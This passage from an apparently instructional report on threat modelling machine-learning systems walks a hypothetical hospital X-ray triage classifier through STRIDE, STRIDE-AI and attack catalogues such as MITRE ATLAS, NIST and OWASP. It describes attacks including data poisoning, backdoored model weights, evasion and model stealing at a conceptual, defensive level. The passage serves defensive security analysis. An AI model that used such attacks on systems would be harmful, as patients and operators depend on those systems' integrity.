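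T3 fits less well. The backdoor comes from the hub, but the chart doesn't apply tampering to external entities such as the hub, so the team records T3 against flow 9. A prompt about tampering with a flow makes people think of someone altering the file during the download, when whoever uploaded the weights may have already planted the backdoor. An ML engineer who knows about backdoors will still write T3 in this cell, but a network engineer will write "corrupted download" and propose comparing checksums.

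For T7, an outsider who breaks into the archive and refiles an image is clearly tampering, but the archive's own administrator can do this without breaking in. The team could easily dismiss the cell on the grounds that only authorised staff can write to the archive. In 1999 Kohnfelder and Garg listed rogue administrators and physical security separately, as threats that software can't completely address, but still wanted reviewers to record whether the product did anything about them. A hospital has more options than a software company, such as requiring two people to approve a change of patient identifier.

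Some of the other 60 cells also contain threats. Tampering with flow 6 or flow 8 leads to the same poisoned training set as T1, so the team can merge them with T1. Blocking flow 10 keeps new weights out of the registry, which does little immediate harm because last month's model keeps running. The team can dismiss this threat and record the reason, so that a colleague can object if the vendor is about to replace a model known to be faulty.

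Pairing a STRIDE letter with an element doesn't yet give the analyst a concrete attack. Hernan and colleagues use threat trees to break a threat, such as tampering with a data flow, into more specific questions. One is whether the flow has time stamps or counters to stop someone from resending an old message. In their sales example, this question led to an attack that the walk had missed, in which a salesperson submits the same figures twice. For T8, the same question suggests that an attacker who can't forge a score could resend yesterday's. The sorter would then show a worklist that looks normal but is a day out of date.

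Each of the fifteen STRIDE trees in Shostack's 2014 collection ends with a node labelled "other". He notes that this makes each tree technically complete, because "other" includes everything. He advises most people not to spend long on that node.

### STRIDE-AI

Mauri and Damiani adapted STRIDE to ML by starting from assets instead of diagram elements. *STRIDE-AI* (2021) concentrated on data, and *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022) extended the method to models and other assets. The 2022 version combines STRIDE with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a safety technique in which a team lists the ways each part of a system could fail and the consequences of each failure.

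The team first lists assets by the stage of the ML life cycle that produces or uses them. The stages run from requirements and data management through learning, tuning and deployment to maintenance. Raw data belongs to data management, labelled and validation data to learning, and inferences (the model's outputs) to deployment and maintenance. A model's parameters, the tools that train it and the people involved also count as assets.

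For each asset, the team then writes down what it is for and what it must not do, and asks how it could fail, whether through malice or for innocent reasons. Labelled data fails when enough labels are wrong or missing. Validation data can fail with less damage, because developers often stop training when the error on the validation set rises too much, and a single altered item may be enough to cause a false rise that ends training early. The people responsible for the assets do most of this work, and the security analysts take over to match failures to threats.

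Next, the team decides which security property each failure violates. Mauri and Damiani rewrote all six properties for ML:

| Property | Meaning for an ML system | Threat |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | The model verifiably produced the output | Spoofing |
| Integrity | Unauthorised parties can't change or add to information in the life cycle | Tampering |
| Non-repudiation | Nobody can deny that the output came from the model | Repudiation |
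| Confidentiality | Using the model exposes only its input and output | Information disclosure |
| Availability | The model computes useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Denial of service |
| Authorization | Only authorised parties can submit inputs and receive outputs | Elevation of privilege |

The definition of availability changes the most. In ordinary security, a service is available if it answers requests. Under the new definition, a triage classifier that answers every request promptly but returns meaningless scores is unavailable, so an attacker who adds enough random examples to the training set to make the scores meaningless has carried out a denial of service.

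They define confidentiality for a training set more exactly. Let *f* be the training set and *F* the model trained on it. Let *F′* be a second model trained on *f* − {*e*} + {*r*}, the same set with one entry *e* replaced by a random entry *r*. The training set is confidential if an observer of *F* can infer the same information about *e* as an observer of *F′*. In the triage system, *e* could be one patient's X-ray, and meeting the definition would rule out membership inference. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fail the definition by construction. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the stored example most similar to the new one, so anyone who receives the model also receives the training set.

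Once the properties are settled, the table gives the threat paired with each one. Labelled data needs authenticity and integrity, so its threats are spoofing and tampering. A trained model needs integrity and availability, so its threats are tampering and denial of service. The last step is to work out the conditions under which each threat could occur.

Mauri and Damiani applied the method to a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations for Lightsource, a renewable energy company. Sensors send readings to an on-site data logger, which passes them to the company's computers. A separate platform, TOREADOR, trains the model and returns predictions that the company uses to decide on maintenance.

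For the stream of training data, they drew a tampering tree with two branches. An attacker could inject false readings or flip the labels of genuine ones. The loggers sign every reading, so an expert could cross out the injection branch. But the company adds the labels after the logger has signed, so a valid signature is no evidence that the label is right. The triage system has the same weakness, because even if the scanner signed every X-ray, the labels would still come from the reports, and T1 would remain.

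Tampering with the trained model includes a less obvious threat. Someone with remote access to the platform could switch the model from a graphics processor to an ordinary one, doubling its response time, so that predictions are out of date when they arrive. An attacker could do the same to the X-ray classifier without changing an image, a weight or a score, and the worklist would become out of date (H3).

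Mauri and Damiani finished by scoring the threats with DREAD, which rates damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability from 1 to 10. Spoofing of the training data averaged 4.0, tampering with it 4.4 and tampering with the model 5.2, all medium risk. These averages deserve little weight, because Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and suit only a quick first assessment, and Shostack had objected in 2008 that DREAD adds numbers without defining their scales.

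The case shows that analysts can apply the procedure to a real system and that it leads them to assets, such as validation data, that a conventional diagram might omit. But the method's inventors ran the demonstration themselves, with no second team using plain STRIDE on the same system and no independent list to check for missed threats.

Their mapping also has some odd entries. It omits denial of service for labelled data, although one of the attacks beside that entry targets availability. The list of failure modes includes tampering with hyperparameters, but the mapping gives their threats as disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. It also omits tampering for raw data, although the example beside that entry is an attacker who stealthily modifies raw data to get a particular response from the model. A team that copies the mapping without rereading the failure modes will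 miss these threats.

### Evasion has no obvious cell

The raw-data example is a perturbation attack, a form of evasion in which small changes to the input produce a wrong output. Evasion is hard to identify using STRIDE.

Suppose the triage team is checking flow 2, which carries X-rays from the hospital to the vendor, for tampering threats. Someone says that an intruder could alter an image on the way, and the team sensibly decides to encrypt and sign the traffic. But an engineer who thinks of an altered image will probably imagine the wrong patient's chest or a blank file, which the radiologist would notice on opening it. The word "tampering" doesn't suggest that a change invisible to the radiologist could send an urgent X-ray to the bottom of the queue. The prompts for the inference process don't help much either, because the attacker doesn't change its code or weights.

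Shostack drew this conclusion himself in the 2020 Shostack + Friends Blog post with the sketch of an X-ray system. He would not generally expect a STRIDE-centred analysis to find perturbation attacks unless the analysts had special training. Although this is a judgement rather than a measurement, it carries some weight because he had been in charge of Microsoft's threat modelling method.

Trained analysts can, however, treat evasion as tampering with an input. Shostack makes the same point about his X-ray example, in which the attacker has tampered with a file. He left open whether it's best to treat the new attacks as subsets of STRIDE or to build a new model of attacks, and was trying the STRIDE approach in his online classes. Mauri and Damiani also assigned tampering to the stream of live input data in their solar case.

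This settles how to classify evasion once somebody has thought of it. But a team walking a diagram needs the cell to prompt it to think of the threat, and trained analysts think of it because they already know about ML attacks. Narrowing this gap takes fairly little work. Shostack wrote in 2008 that more specific guidance for each cell would be very helpful, because tampering with a web request is very different from tampering with a call between two programs on one machine. A team can write its own guidance for flows that lead to a model, starting with the question of whether a change that no person would notice could alter the output. Today's X-ray travels along flows 1, 2 and 3 of the triage diagram, so this adds three questions to the 72 cells.

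Even a trained analyst can be unable to record a threat in the diagram, though. If someone puts a piece of metal under a patient's gown, the scanner produces an accurate image, every flow delivers it intact, and any signature on it is valid. The scanner is an external entity, so the only STRIDE categories that apply to it are spoofing and repudiation. The diagram has no place for this threat unless the team has added a physical link at the scanner.

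Users of STRIDE-AI find evasion differently. Mauri and Damiani list it among the known attacks on deployed models, along with membership inference and several others. All six STRIDE categories apply to deployed models, so the categories do not narrow down the threats. The analyst instead learns of evasion from the list of attacks, in effect looking it up in a small catalogue.

### Many cells, few connections

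Shostack reported that a typical Microsoft diagram had between 10 and 150 elements. At the triage system's average of about 3.4 cells per element, a diagram of 150 elements would have more than 500 cells. *A Study on the Security Requirements Analysis to build a Zero Trust-based Remote Work Environment* (2024) listed 402 threats from a per-element analysis. Even the small triage system would take twelve hours at ten minutes a cell, and people would probably lose concentration well before the end.

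Hernan and colleagues suggest drawing similar elements as one if they are on the same side of a trust boundary. Merging preprocessing with inference would remove a process and flow 3, leaving 63 cells, but a team would then be more likely to miss an attack that Mauri and Damiani list, in which an image changes its appearance when a program scales it to a specific size. The triage system's preprocessing resizes every X-ray, so a radiologist could open an ordinary-looking image while the classifier scores something different.

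More cells don't help with threats that several elements produce together. Hernan and colleagues admit they can't show that parts individually safe from spoofing stay safe when combined into a system. They write that threats frequently appear only then, because joining the parts breaks an assumption behind one of them. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) likewise reports that STRIDE worked well for single components in a test bed for synchrophasors, instruments that take time-stamped measurements of a power grid, but that analysts could miss threats that arise only between components.

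In the triage system, T11 looks like a record-keeping fault, and a team could reasonably rank it low. The vendor might also tolerate T2 for a while because it would notice altered weights and restore the old ones within days. The two are worse together because, after the vendor restores the weights, the hospital has to find and recheck the X-rays that the altered model scored, and without a record of versions it doesn't know which they are.

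Threat trees don't close this gap. Shostack limited his to first-order threats, because an attacker who has taken over a machine can tamper with everything on it, and drawing all of that would produce a maze. Hernan and colleagues also advise against tracing every follow-up consequence. This is reasonable for a security team, since blocking the first step usually blocks the rest, but a safety team needs to trace the consequences because the hazard is one of them.

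Applying STRIDE per interaction helps a little, but it covers one exchange at a time. The false report in T10 enters the training set through flow 6 and goes to retraining through flow 8. It changes the weights, which reach the registry through flow 10 and inference through flow 11. The changed weights produce a low score, which reaches the sorter through flow 4 and the radiologist through flow 5. Somebody has to follow T10 through all six flows to see that it can delay an urgent X-ray, and neither variant of STRIDE includes that step.

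## Looking threats up in a catalogue

STRIDE's questions work best when someone on the team already knows the kinds of attack that would answer them. A catalogue supplies that knowledge by listing attacks that researchers have demonstrated or intruders have carried out. The team then has to decide which of these attacks could happen to its own system.

### What the main catalogues contain

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of the ways adversaries attack AI systems. A tactic in ATLAS is what the attacker wants to achieve at one step, such as getting access to a model, and a technique is a way to achieve it. According to MITRE (2021), 14 of the 16 tactics in an early version came from ATT&CK, its older catalogue of ordinary computer intrusions. The other two are specific to AI and cover access to the model and the preparation of attacks on it. CyberDefenders'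 *MITRE ATLAS* explains that access matters because someone who holds a model's weights is in a very different position from someone who can only send it queries.

Each entry describes a technique and links to related entries. MISP, a project for sharing information about threats, keeps a copy of MITRE's entry on replicating a private model. The attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses the outputs as labels to train a second model that behaves like the original. The entry links to the technique of crafting adversarial data, because the attacker can practise on the second model. Since September 2025, MITRE's data have also included a maturity level for each technique, which records how strong the evidence for it is. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines a "feasible" technique as one that has worked in a research or academic setting.

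Many ATLAS entries are steps towards a threat and would do no harm alone. For example, one entry describes searching published research to learn how an organisation uses ML. A hospital wouldn't list that as a danger to patients, but it might reconsider publishing every detail of its classifier.

ATLAS has grown quickly, from 30 techniques and 17 sub-techniques in October 2021 to 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in September 2025. CyberDefenders puts the May 2026 release at roughly 101 techniques, or about 170 with sub-techniques. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, gives the same total, along with 57 case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now issues a release every month, so the count has probably risen since.

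NIST's taxonomy is smaller and changes less often. The current edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, dates from March 2025. Its index lists 23 attacks with distinct numbers, 15 of which appear under predictive AI, the branch for models that classify or forecast, which includes the triage classifier. The taxonomy groups attacks by what the attacker violates, such as integrity or privacy, and links each attack to the capabilities it needs, such as control of the training data, control of the input to the deployed model, or the ability to send queries. Backdoor poisoning, for example, normally needs control of the training data to plant the flaw and control of the input to present the trigger. The report has a known error on page x, where the index begins, so it is worth checking NIST's corrections before copying the index.

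OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, runs the AI Exchange, which has over 300 pages on threats and defences. OWASP's *AI Security Overview* includes a matrix of 18 threat categories that shows which asset each threat harms and where the attacker acts. The Exchange covers only AI-specific assets and leaves others, such as a user database, to other resources.

OWASP also publishes top-ten lists, including one for large language models. It describes the lists as a way to raise awareness and says the language-model list is intentionally incomplete. That list omits the security of prompts, for instance.

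| Catalogue | Edition | Size | Grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | May 2026 | 16 tactics, about 170 techniques and sub-techniques | What the attacker wants at each step |
| NIST taxonomy | March 2025 | 23 attacks, 15 of them on predictive AI | Type of AI, then what the attacker violates |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Changes continuously | 18 threat categories | Asset harmed, then where the attacker acts |
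| OWASP top ten for language models | Revised from time to time | 10 risks | Severity |

### Microsoft's eleven threats

The 2019 guidance by Marshall and colleagues combines review questions for examining a team's own system with a catalogue of eleven threats. Each threat has a severity and a "traditional parallel", a familiar security problem that resembles it.

| Threat | Traditional parallel | Severity |
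|---|---|---|
| 1a. Altered input passes as a member of a class it doesn't belong to | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| 1b. Altered input gets the label the attacker wants | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| 1c. Altered input gets any wrong label | Temporary denial of service | Important |
| 1d. Altered input lowers the model's confidence in the right answer | Temporary denial of service | Important |
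| 2a. Targeted data poisoning | Trojaned computer that keeps the attacker on the network | Critical |
| 2b. Indiscriminate data poisoning | Denial of service by an authenticated user | Important |
| 3. Model inversion (recovering private training data) | Covert information disclosure | Important, or critical for sensitive personal data |
| 4. Membership inference | Data privacy | Left to privacy staff |
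| 5. Model stealing | Read-only tampering or information disclosure | Important for security-sensitive models, otherwise moderate |
| 6. Reprogramming a model to do another task | Abuse of the service | Important to critical |
| 7. Adversarial example in the physical world | Elevation of privilege, remote code execution | Critical |
| 8. ML provider that recovers the training data | Targeted information disclosure | Important for personal data, otherwise moderate |
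| 9. Attack on the ML supply chain | Compromised outside component, app store that hosts malware | Critical |
| 10. Backdoored model from an outside trainer | Compromised security component or update mechanism | Critical |
| 11. Exploited software dependencies | Compromised open-source component, web server flaw | Up to critical |

The parallels help a security engineer understand an unfamiliar attack, but they are loose. Marshall and colleagues compare targeted evasion to elevation of privilege because the attacker controls the model, whereas Shostack, and Mauri and Damiani, treat it as tampering. A team that merges its lists by STRIDE category could therefore record one attack twice. The parallel for model stealing ends with a question mark in the original, which suggests the comparison was difficult to make.

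The severity ratings suit a software company and don't carry over to a hospital. Random misclassification (1c) ranks below targeted misclassification partly because its effect is temporary. In the triage system, a single random error could leave a patient with a collapsed lung at the bottom of the queue for an afternoon, even if the next score was correct. A safety team should use the threats on this list but not the ratings.

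### A list that began as a walk

In January 2020, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a research group, published a catalogue of risks in a generic ML system. *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020) divides the system into nine components and examines each one for risks. It lists 78, each labelled by component. For example, [raw:2:trustworthiness] is the second risk for "raw data in the world". That component has 13 risks, according to *Security Engineering for Machine Learning* (McGraw, 2021), in which McGraw calls data the most important aspect of ML security.

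Most of the nine components are easy to find in the triage diagram. Raw data corresponds to the image archive, datasets to the training set, and the model to the weights in the registry. The learning algorithm and evaluation are both inside retraining. Inputs travel on flow 3, the inference algorithm is the inference process, and outputs leave on flow 4. The triage diagram leaves out dataset assembly, which would be the program that puts labels and images into the training set. The generic system has no counterpart to the worklist sorter, or to a radiologist whose reports become labels, because those are specific to this hospital.

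McGraw and colleagues anticipated this, offering the list as a baseline and writing that each ML design deserves its own analysis. McGraw reports that when BIML repeated the exercise for large language models in 2024, it produced a different list of 81 risks. BIML presents the later analysis as a more specific use case, and a team likewise makes its analysis more specific when it replaces the generic drawing with its own.

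Shostack reviewed the 2020 list on the Shostack + Friends Blog and found it hard to use for finding threats. He couldn't tell which problems belonged under "data confidentiality" and which under "storage". The list mixes things an attacker could do with consequences, such as legal trouble, and the analysis covers components but not the data flows between them. He concluded that it was more useful as an analysis than as an analytic tool, but thought a tool could be built on it. He suggested testing it with its intended readers, and guessed that it would work best for ML security specialists.

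The Berryville list does have an advantage for safety work, because it includes design flaws that need no attacker. One is [raw:8:looping], a feedback loop in which a model's output later becomes its input. The triage system has an indirect loop of this kind. If radiologists read low-scored X-rays less carefully, they will miss more in them, and the next model, trained on their reports, will learn that such images are not urgent.

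### The lookup, step by step

1. Fix the edition. Write down the release number or date and keep a copy. For ATLAS, MITRE's *ATLAS Data* puts everything in one file with a version number. The AI Exchange has no editions, but OWASP offers a PDF snapshot.
2. For each entry, note what the attack assumes: the stage of the life cycle, the type of model, and what the attacker must be able to read, change or query.
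3. Compare those assumptions with the diagram. Mark the entry applicable, not applicable or unknown, and give the reason.
4. Rewrite each applicable entry as a sentence about the system's own parts, naming who could do it and where.
5. Send each unknown to someone who can answer it, and change the mark when the answer arrives.

The fourth step takes the most work and is the easiest to skip. An entry that reads "Data poisoning: applicable" gives a safety engineer nothing to trace. A more useful entry identifies the attacker, the route and the delay before the attack takes effect, as in "Someone who can edit radiology reports adds false labels through flow 6, and the next monthly retraining learns from them."

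OWASP has a similar procedure, with questions that quickly rule entries in or out, such as who trains the model and whether it performs a classification task. The team then considers how much harm each remaining threat could do, which leaves a fairly short list. OWASP also suggests asking whether anyone would gain from an attack. Its example is a system that diagnoses skin disease from a photograph. Patients usually gain nothing from a wrong diagnosis, although one might fake a disease to claim compensation from a restaurant.

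A safety team should record motive separately and not use it to mark an entry "not applicable". In the triage system, patients gain nothing from a score that is too low, but an impatient patient might want one that is too high. Each patient who wrongly reaches the top of the queue makes a more urgent case wait longer. A team that considered only the interests of the patient whose score was attacked would miss that delay.

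### The lookup on the triage system

The example below uses OWASP's 18 categories, the 11 threats listed by Marshall and colleagues, and one entry from NIST. Like everything about the triage system, it is illustrative.

| Catalogue entry | Mark | In the triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning (OWASP) | Applicable | T1: poisoned training set |
| Model poisoning in development or at runtime (OWASP) | Applicable | T2: altered weights in the registry |
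| Supply-chain model poisoning (OWASP) | Applicable | T3: backdoored weights from the hub |
| AI resource exhaustion (OWASP) | Applicable | T4: flooded inference service |
| Input data leak (OWASP) | Applicable | T5: stolen patient images |
| Exploited software dependencies (Marshall and colleagues) | Applicable | T6: exploited library in the inference service |
| Evasion (OWASP) | Applicable | T13: slightly altered X-ray gets a wrong score |
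| Model exfiltration by collecting inputs and outputs (OWASP) | Applicable | T14: model copied through repeated queries |
| Model inversion and membership inference (OWASP) | Applicable | T15: someone infers that a patient was in the training data |
| Direct and indirect prompt injection (OWASP) | Not applicable | The classifier takes images and doesn't follow instructions |
| Output that contains conventional injection (OWASP) | Not applicable | The classifier outputs a number, not text |
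| Energy-latency attack (NIST) | Unknown | Depends on whether an image can change how long scoring takes |

An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make a model consume unusual amounts of time or power. Only the vendor knows whether that could happen here, so the team asks the vendor.

The table leaves out six of OWASP's categories. Three cover leaked training data and stolen weights. These apply, but the team can merge the leaked data with T5, and the walk through the inference process already included copying the weights from memory. A fourth, for training data that appears in a model's output, doesn't apply because this model outputs only a single score. The other two are catch-all categories for ordinary security threats.

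The lookup finds T1 to T6 again and adds three threats that the walk missed. The team might write T13 as "An intruder who can write to the image archive changes an urgent X-ray so slightly that no radiologist would notice, and the classifier scores it as routine." Marshall and colleagues have a separate entry for physical versions of this attack, such as shining a coloured light on a stop sign. That entry should lead the team to ask what a person could place in front of the scanner, which no cell in the ordinary diagram covered.

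T14 might read: "Someone who can add images to the archive and see their scores does so thousands of times and trains a copy of the model on the results." When the team used STRIDE's information disclosure prompt, they thought of a thief taking the weights. The attacker in T14 instead learns the model's behaviour from its normal answers, without taking anything. Marshall and colleagues propose defences that include rounding the confidence values the model returns, since few legitimate users need many decimal places. The sorter only has to put images in order, so rounding might make little difference to the hospital.

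In T15, an outsider who already has someone's X-ray gets the system to score it and judges from the result that the model was trained on it. Marshall and colleagues mention research that predicted a patient's main medical procedure from details such as age, gender and hospital. OWASP advises considering this attack only if being in the training data is itself sensitive, as it is for hospital patients.

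T14 and T15 require someone to submit images and see the scores. The diagram shows one way to do that, through the archive and flow 4. If the vendor also lets other customers query the classifier, many more people could carry out these attacks, so whether it does is another question for the vendor.

### Threats that depend on the hospital's wiring

The lookup misses T7 and T9 to T12 because they depend on how this hospital connected its parts. T8, a score altered on its way to the sorter, also depends on those connections, but it matches a Berryville entry, [output:1:direct], for an attacker who gets between an ML system and the world and changes the output directly. A team that uses only OWASP's categories and the eleven threats finds T8 only through the walk. If the team adds the Berryville list, the walk and the lookup both find seven threats (T1 to T6 and T8), and the walk alone finds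 the other five.

The other five threats have entries that nearly match. In T7, for example, someone refiles an image under another patient. Berryville's [raw:10:metadata] includes tampering with the information attached to an image, which would cover a patient identifier, but the entry is about tampering that confuses the model. In T7, the model scores the image correctly and the hospital gives the score to the wrong person.

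OWASP's resource exhaustion entry is about overloading the AI, whereas the attacker in T9 blocks the sorter, an ordinary program, and leaves the classifier running. T12 is an unauthorised change to the sorter's urgency threshold. OWASP advises retesting a system after a threshold changes, but this doesn't help if nobody knows about the change.

OWASP's closest advice for T11, the missing record of which model version produced a score, is to record the version alongside test results. A vendor could follow that advice and still not record which version produced the scores it sends to the hospital each day.

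T10 is the hardest to judge. An attacker uses a radiologist's account to write false reports, which become labels. Every catalogue includes the outcome, poisoned training data. In OWASP's example, however, the attacker hacks into the training database, which the hospital's attacker doesn't need to do. ATLAS may bring a team closer to identifying T10, since MITRE imported some of its techniques from ATT&CK. But even with an entry on stolen accounts, the team would need the diagram to see that this hospital's reports become next month's labels.

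OWASP's catch-all category for generic runtime threats applies to any asset, and so to all five, but only in the way that the "other" node makes Shostack's threat trees complete. A team that counts a match with the catch-all as a finding will report full coverage without having learned about any particular threat.

### How a lookup goes wrong

The most common problem with catalogue entries is that they are too general to act on. Microsoft's *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling* lists five attacks in a sentence or so each, and its supply-chain entry says only that adversaries can poison third-party data and models. A vendor that downloads weights from a hub can't tell from this what to change. Step 4 exposes the problem because somebody has to write down which data, model and supplier are involved. If nobody can, the entry should remain "unknown".

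Another risk is that people read a ranked list as the full set. The top ten in the Berryville analysis refers to 16 of the 78 risks, so a team that stops there skips the other 62, including the feedback loop. McGraw and colleagues put adversarial examples first but say that the attention they receive may be disproportionate and may swamp other important risks. Filters can have the same effect. Cunningham and Dotter describe a new ATLAS filter for sorting techniques by maturity, which helps users decide what to fix first. However, someone who uses it before the lookup won't consider attacks that have so far worked only in a laboratory.

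Without a diagram, a team risks wrongly marking a threat "not applicable", because the reason for doing so often sounds convincing. Suppose the hospital does its own lookup. Its radiologists write the training labels, so they are the people best placed to poison the training set and to prevent poisoning. But the hospital would correctly answer OWASP's question about who trains the model by naming the vendor. OWASP's questions would then direct it to supply-chain poisoning, since they raise data poisoning only for organisations that train models themselves, and the hospital would dismiss data poisoning. The hospital could make a similar mistake with OWASP's question about whether the model can trigger actions. The sorter reorders the queue as soon as the classifier's output arrives, but the hospital could overlook this because the classifier itself only produces a number.

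Finally, an attack may be newer than the edition of the catalogue a team is using. Energy-latency attacks are in NIST's 2025 taxonomy but have no entry of their own in Microsoft's 2019 list of eleven threats, so a team using only that list would not have asked the vendor about them. NIST counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial ML between 2021 and July 2024, and no catalogue can keep up with all of them.

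An edition goes out of date faster for some systems than for others, though. Cunningham and Dotter report that recent work on ATLAS expanded its coverage of large language models and of agentic systems, which can take actions with little human oversight. Much of that material doesn't apply to an X-ray classifier, and a team that kept its marks and reasons from the previous lookup needs to read only new or changed entries.

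## Combining the walk with a catalogue

The system walk found twelve threats to the triage system, and the catalogue lookup found nine. A team that has done both needs one list to pass to hazard identification. It can merge the two lists at the end or bring published attacks into the walk, as several recent methods do with software.

### One list of fifteen

Six threats appear on both lists, so the merged list has 12 + 9 − 6 = 15 entries. The triage system is an illustration, so these counts are not evidence of how the two methods compare.

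| Found by | Threats |
|---|---|
| Walk and lookup | T1 poisoned training set; T2 altered weights in the registry; T3 backdoored weights from the hub; T4 flooded inference service; T5 stolen patient images; T6 exploited library in the inference service |
| Walk only | T7 image refiled under another patient; T8 score altered on its way to the sorter; T9 sorter blocked; T10 radiologist's account impersonated to enter false reports; T11 no record of which model version gave a score; T12 urgency threshold changed without authority |
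| Lookup only | T13 slightly altered X-ray gets a wrong score; T14 model copied through repeated queries; T15 someone infers that a patient was in the training data |

The total depends on when the team treats two entries as the same threat. Category names are a poor guide, because some authors file evasion under tampering and others under elevation of privilege. A more useful test is whether a safeguard against one threat would also stop the other. T1 and T10 both end in a poisoned training set, so a team in a hurry would merge them. But tight access control on the training set and the links to it would stop only T1, because the intruder in T10 logs in as a radiologist and sends the labels by the normal route. The team should keep both entries and note that T10 leads to T1.

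It should also record which method found each threat. A threat from the walk already has a place in the diagram, but perhaps nobody has shown that the attack works. Catalogue threats usually have published evidence, so the doubt is whether they can happen in this hospital.

### Walking first or looking up first

In the simplest arrangement, the team finishes the walk and then checks the result against the catalogue. The triage team would work through its 72 cells and then the 30 catalogue entries from the lookup (18 from OWASP, 11 from Marshall and colleagues and one from NIST). At ten minutes each, the walk takes twelve hours and the lookup five. Different people can do the two passes, so that gaps in the walk show what the walkers don't know. For example, if T13, T14 and T15 turn up only in the lookup, the team learns that its walkers don't know much about attacks on models.

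The drawback is that people tend to match a catalogue entry to only one place in the system. The team wrote T13 as an intruder altering an image in the archive. An attacker could also alter the image on flow 1 or flow 2, or exploit the resizing step in preprocessing, but someone checking a finished list will probably tick off "evasion" and move on.

The other order uses catalogue entries as prompts during the walk. At flow 2 the engineers would ask about evasion as well as tampering, which fills the gap that plain STRIDE leaves there. The experiment by Liebl and colleagues gives some indirect support for this, since ready-made symbols on the screen reminded students of components such as microphones. However, the walk would take longer. Asking about all 30 entries at each of the 21 elements would add 630 questions, so the team would first have to match each entry to the few elements where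 it makes sense.

Catalogue prompts can also narrow the search. None of the 30 entries covers the worklist sorter in much detail, because it is an ordinary program, and a team that relies on them will soon move on to other components. If the entries replace the STRIDE questions, the team is likely to miss T7 and T9 through T12. This is a reason to keep asking the STRIDE questions, whichever pass comes first.

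The order matters most when a project runs out of time. A team that has done only the walk has twelve threats, but evasion is not among them. Doing only the catalogue lookup gives nine threats and no deliberate cause for H2, where a result goes to the wrong patient. Which pass is safer to do first depends on what the team already knows. Engineers who are familiar with attacks on ML will think of evasion during the walk anyway, while network engineers are more likely to miss it if they skip the catalogue.

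A reasonable compromise is to walk the diagram, check the catalogue, and then return to the diagram with the threats found only through the catalogue. For T13, the team asks where else someone could alter an image before the classifier scores it. For T14 and T15, it asks who else can submit an image and see the score. Checking three threats against a handful of elements adds little work, and it removes the main weakness of checking a finished list.

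### When the diagram and the catalogue disagree

Some catalogue entries make claims about access that only a diagram can settle. Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* has a column that records whether each attack breaks the ordinary rules of access. It claims that an attacker needs no special privileges to alter an X-ray, a claim Shostack disputed with his sketch. In the Shostack + Friends Blog post of January 2020, he called this column a "poster child" for diagrams.

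His objection is that an outsider can't put an altered copy back into the clinical image store, and it holds even if the copy is in DICOM, the standard format for medical images. He suggested that Microsoft either draw the system and mark where the attacker is, or say exactly what it means by "misuse" and "traditional notions".

Microsoft's claim would be true of a website where anybody can upload a picture for a model to classify, or of a hospital that let patients send in X-rays from another clinic and put them straight into the archive. Shostack was imagining his own version of an X-ray system, so a hospital should check his conclusion against its own diagram before relying on it.

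For the triage system, the diagram supports his view, because T13 requires someone who can write to the archive or interfere with an image on its way to the classifier. If the whole ward shares one archive password, many people can still write to it, but the hospital can change that.

The exception is placing an object in front of the scanner, which requires no account on any computer, so Microsoft's wording holds for that version of the attack. A team should therefore check a catalogue's statement about access against the diagram, and then ask what happens before the first data flow it shows.

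### Matching capabilities to attacks

*Threat Modeling for AI*, Intel's May 2025 paper, combines the two methods more formally. The team records what an adversary could do to each asset, a library lists what each attack requires, and comparing the two gives the list of threats. The team can do the comparison by hand, and the Intel researchers say they have written a program for it.

The work starts with the "adversary footprint". For each stage of the system's life, from data collection to deployment, the team lists the ML assets present. It then goes through the attacks on each asset that its existing security analysis has found, and records the capability each attack would give. It does this separately for adversaries with different access, since an insider and an outsider may gain different things from the same flaw.

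The team enters its written assumptions about external assets, such as the weights from the hub, in the same record. Like a finding, each assumption pairs an asset with a capability, and the later steps treat both alike.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are too coarse for this, so the Intel researchers split them into nine capabilities.

| Capability | Meaning | In the triage system |
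|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Read the whole asset | Copy the entire training set |
| Partially inspect | Read part of it | See the X-rays of one ward |
| Indirectly inspect | Infer its properties from its use or effects | Work out the model's behaviour from its scores |
| Monitor | See whether and how often the system uses it | Count the images that go to the vendor |
| Make arbitrary changes | Change any part without limits | Replace the weights in the registry |
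| Make limited changes | Change part of it, or change it under constraints | Alter an X-ray so slightly that nobody notices |
| Influence | Affect it through a related asset | Change the weights by changing the labels |
| Contribute | Add to it without being able to read it | Send in false reports that become labels |
| Withhold | Prevent access to it | Flood the inference service |

"Contribute" is the least familiar of these. In ordinary security, someone who can write to a store can usually read it too. But an ML system often collects data from people who never see the rest of the collection. The Intel researchers call this capability uniquely prevalent and devastating for AI.

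Some capabilities imply weaker ones. An adversary who can make arbitrary changes to an asset can also inspect it, make limited changes, contribute to it, influence it and withhold it by deleting it. Limited changes imply contributing and influencing, along with partial and indirect inspection. Contributing implies influence only over the adversary's own data. The rules deliberately err towards including capabilities, so that a team has to justify excluding one instead of having to think of it.

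A capability over part of an asset usually gives a weaker capability over the whole. In the paper's example, a dataset combines two sources, and the adversary controls one of them but can't see the other. People inspect the data while labelling it, so the adversary can make only limited changes to the source it controls. This amounts to the capability of contributing to the combined dataset.

The attack library describes each attack by the minimum capabilities it needs. If an entry listed more than the minimum, the analysis would miss attacks by weaker adversaries. An adversary with a stronger capability still meets the requirement under the rules above.

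The comparison can then be written as a single condition. Let *A* be the footprint and *N*(*t*) the set of pairs (asset, capability) that attack *t* needs. Then

*t* is in scope if, for every (*a*, *k*) in *N*(*t*), *A* contains some (*a*, *k′*) where *k′* equals or implies *k*.

If no flaw or assumption matches one of the attack's needs, the attack is out of scope and the team records the unmatched need. If several flaws or assumptions match the same need, the team records all of them.

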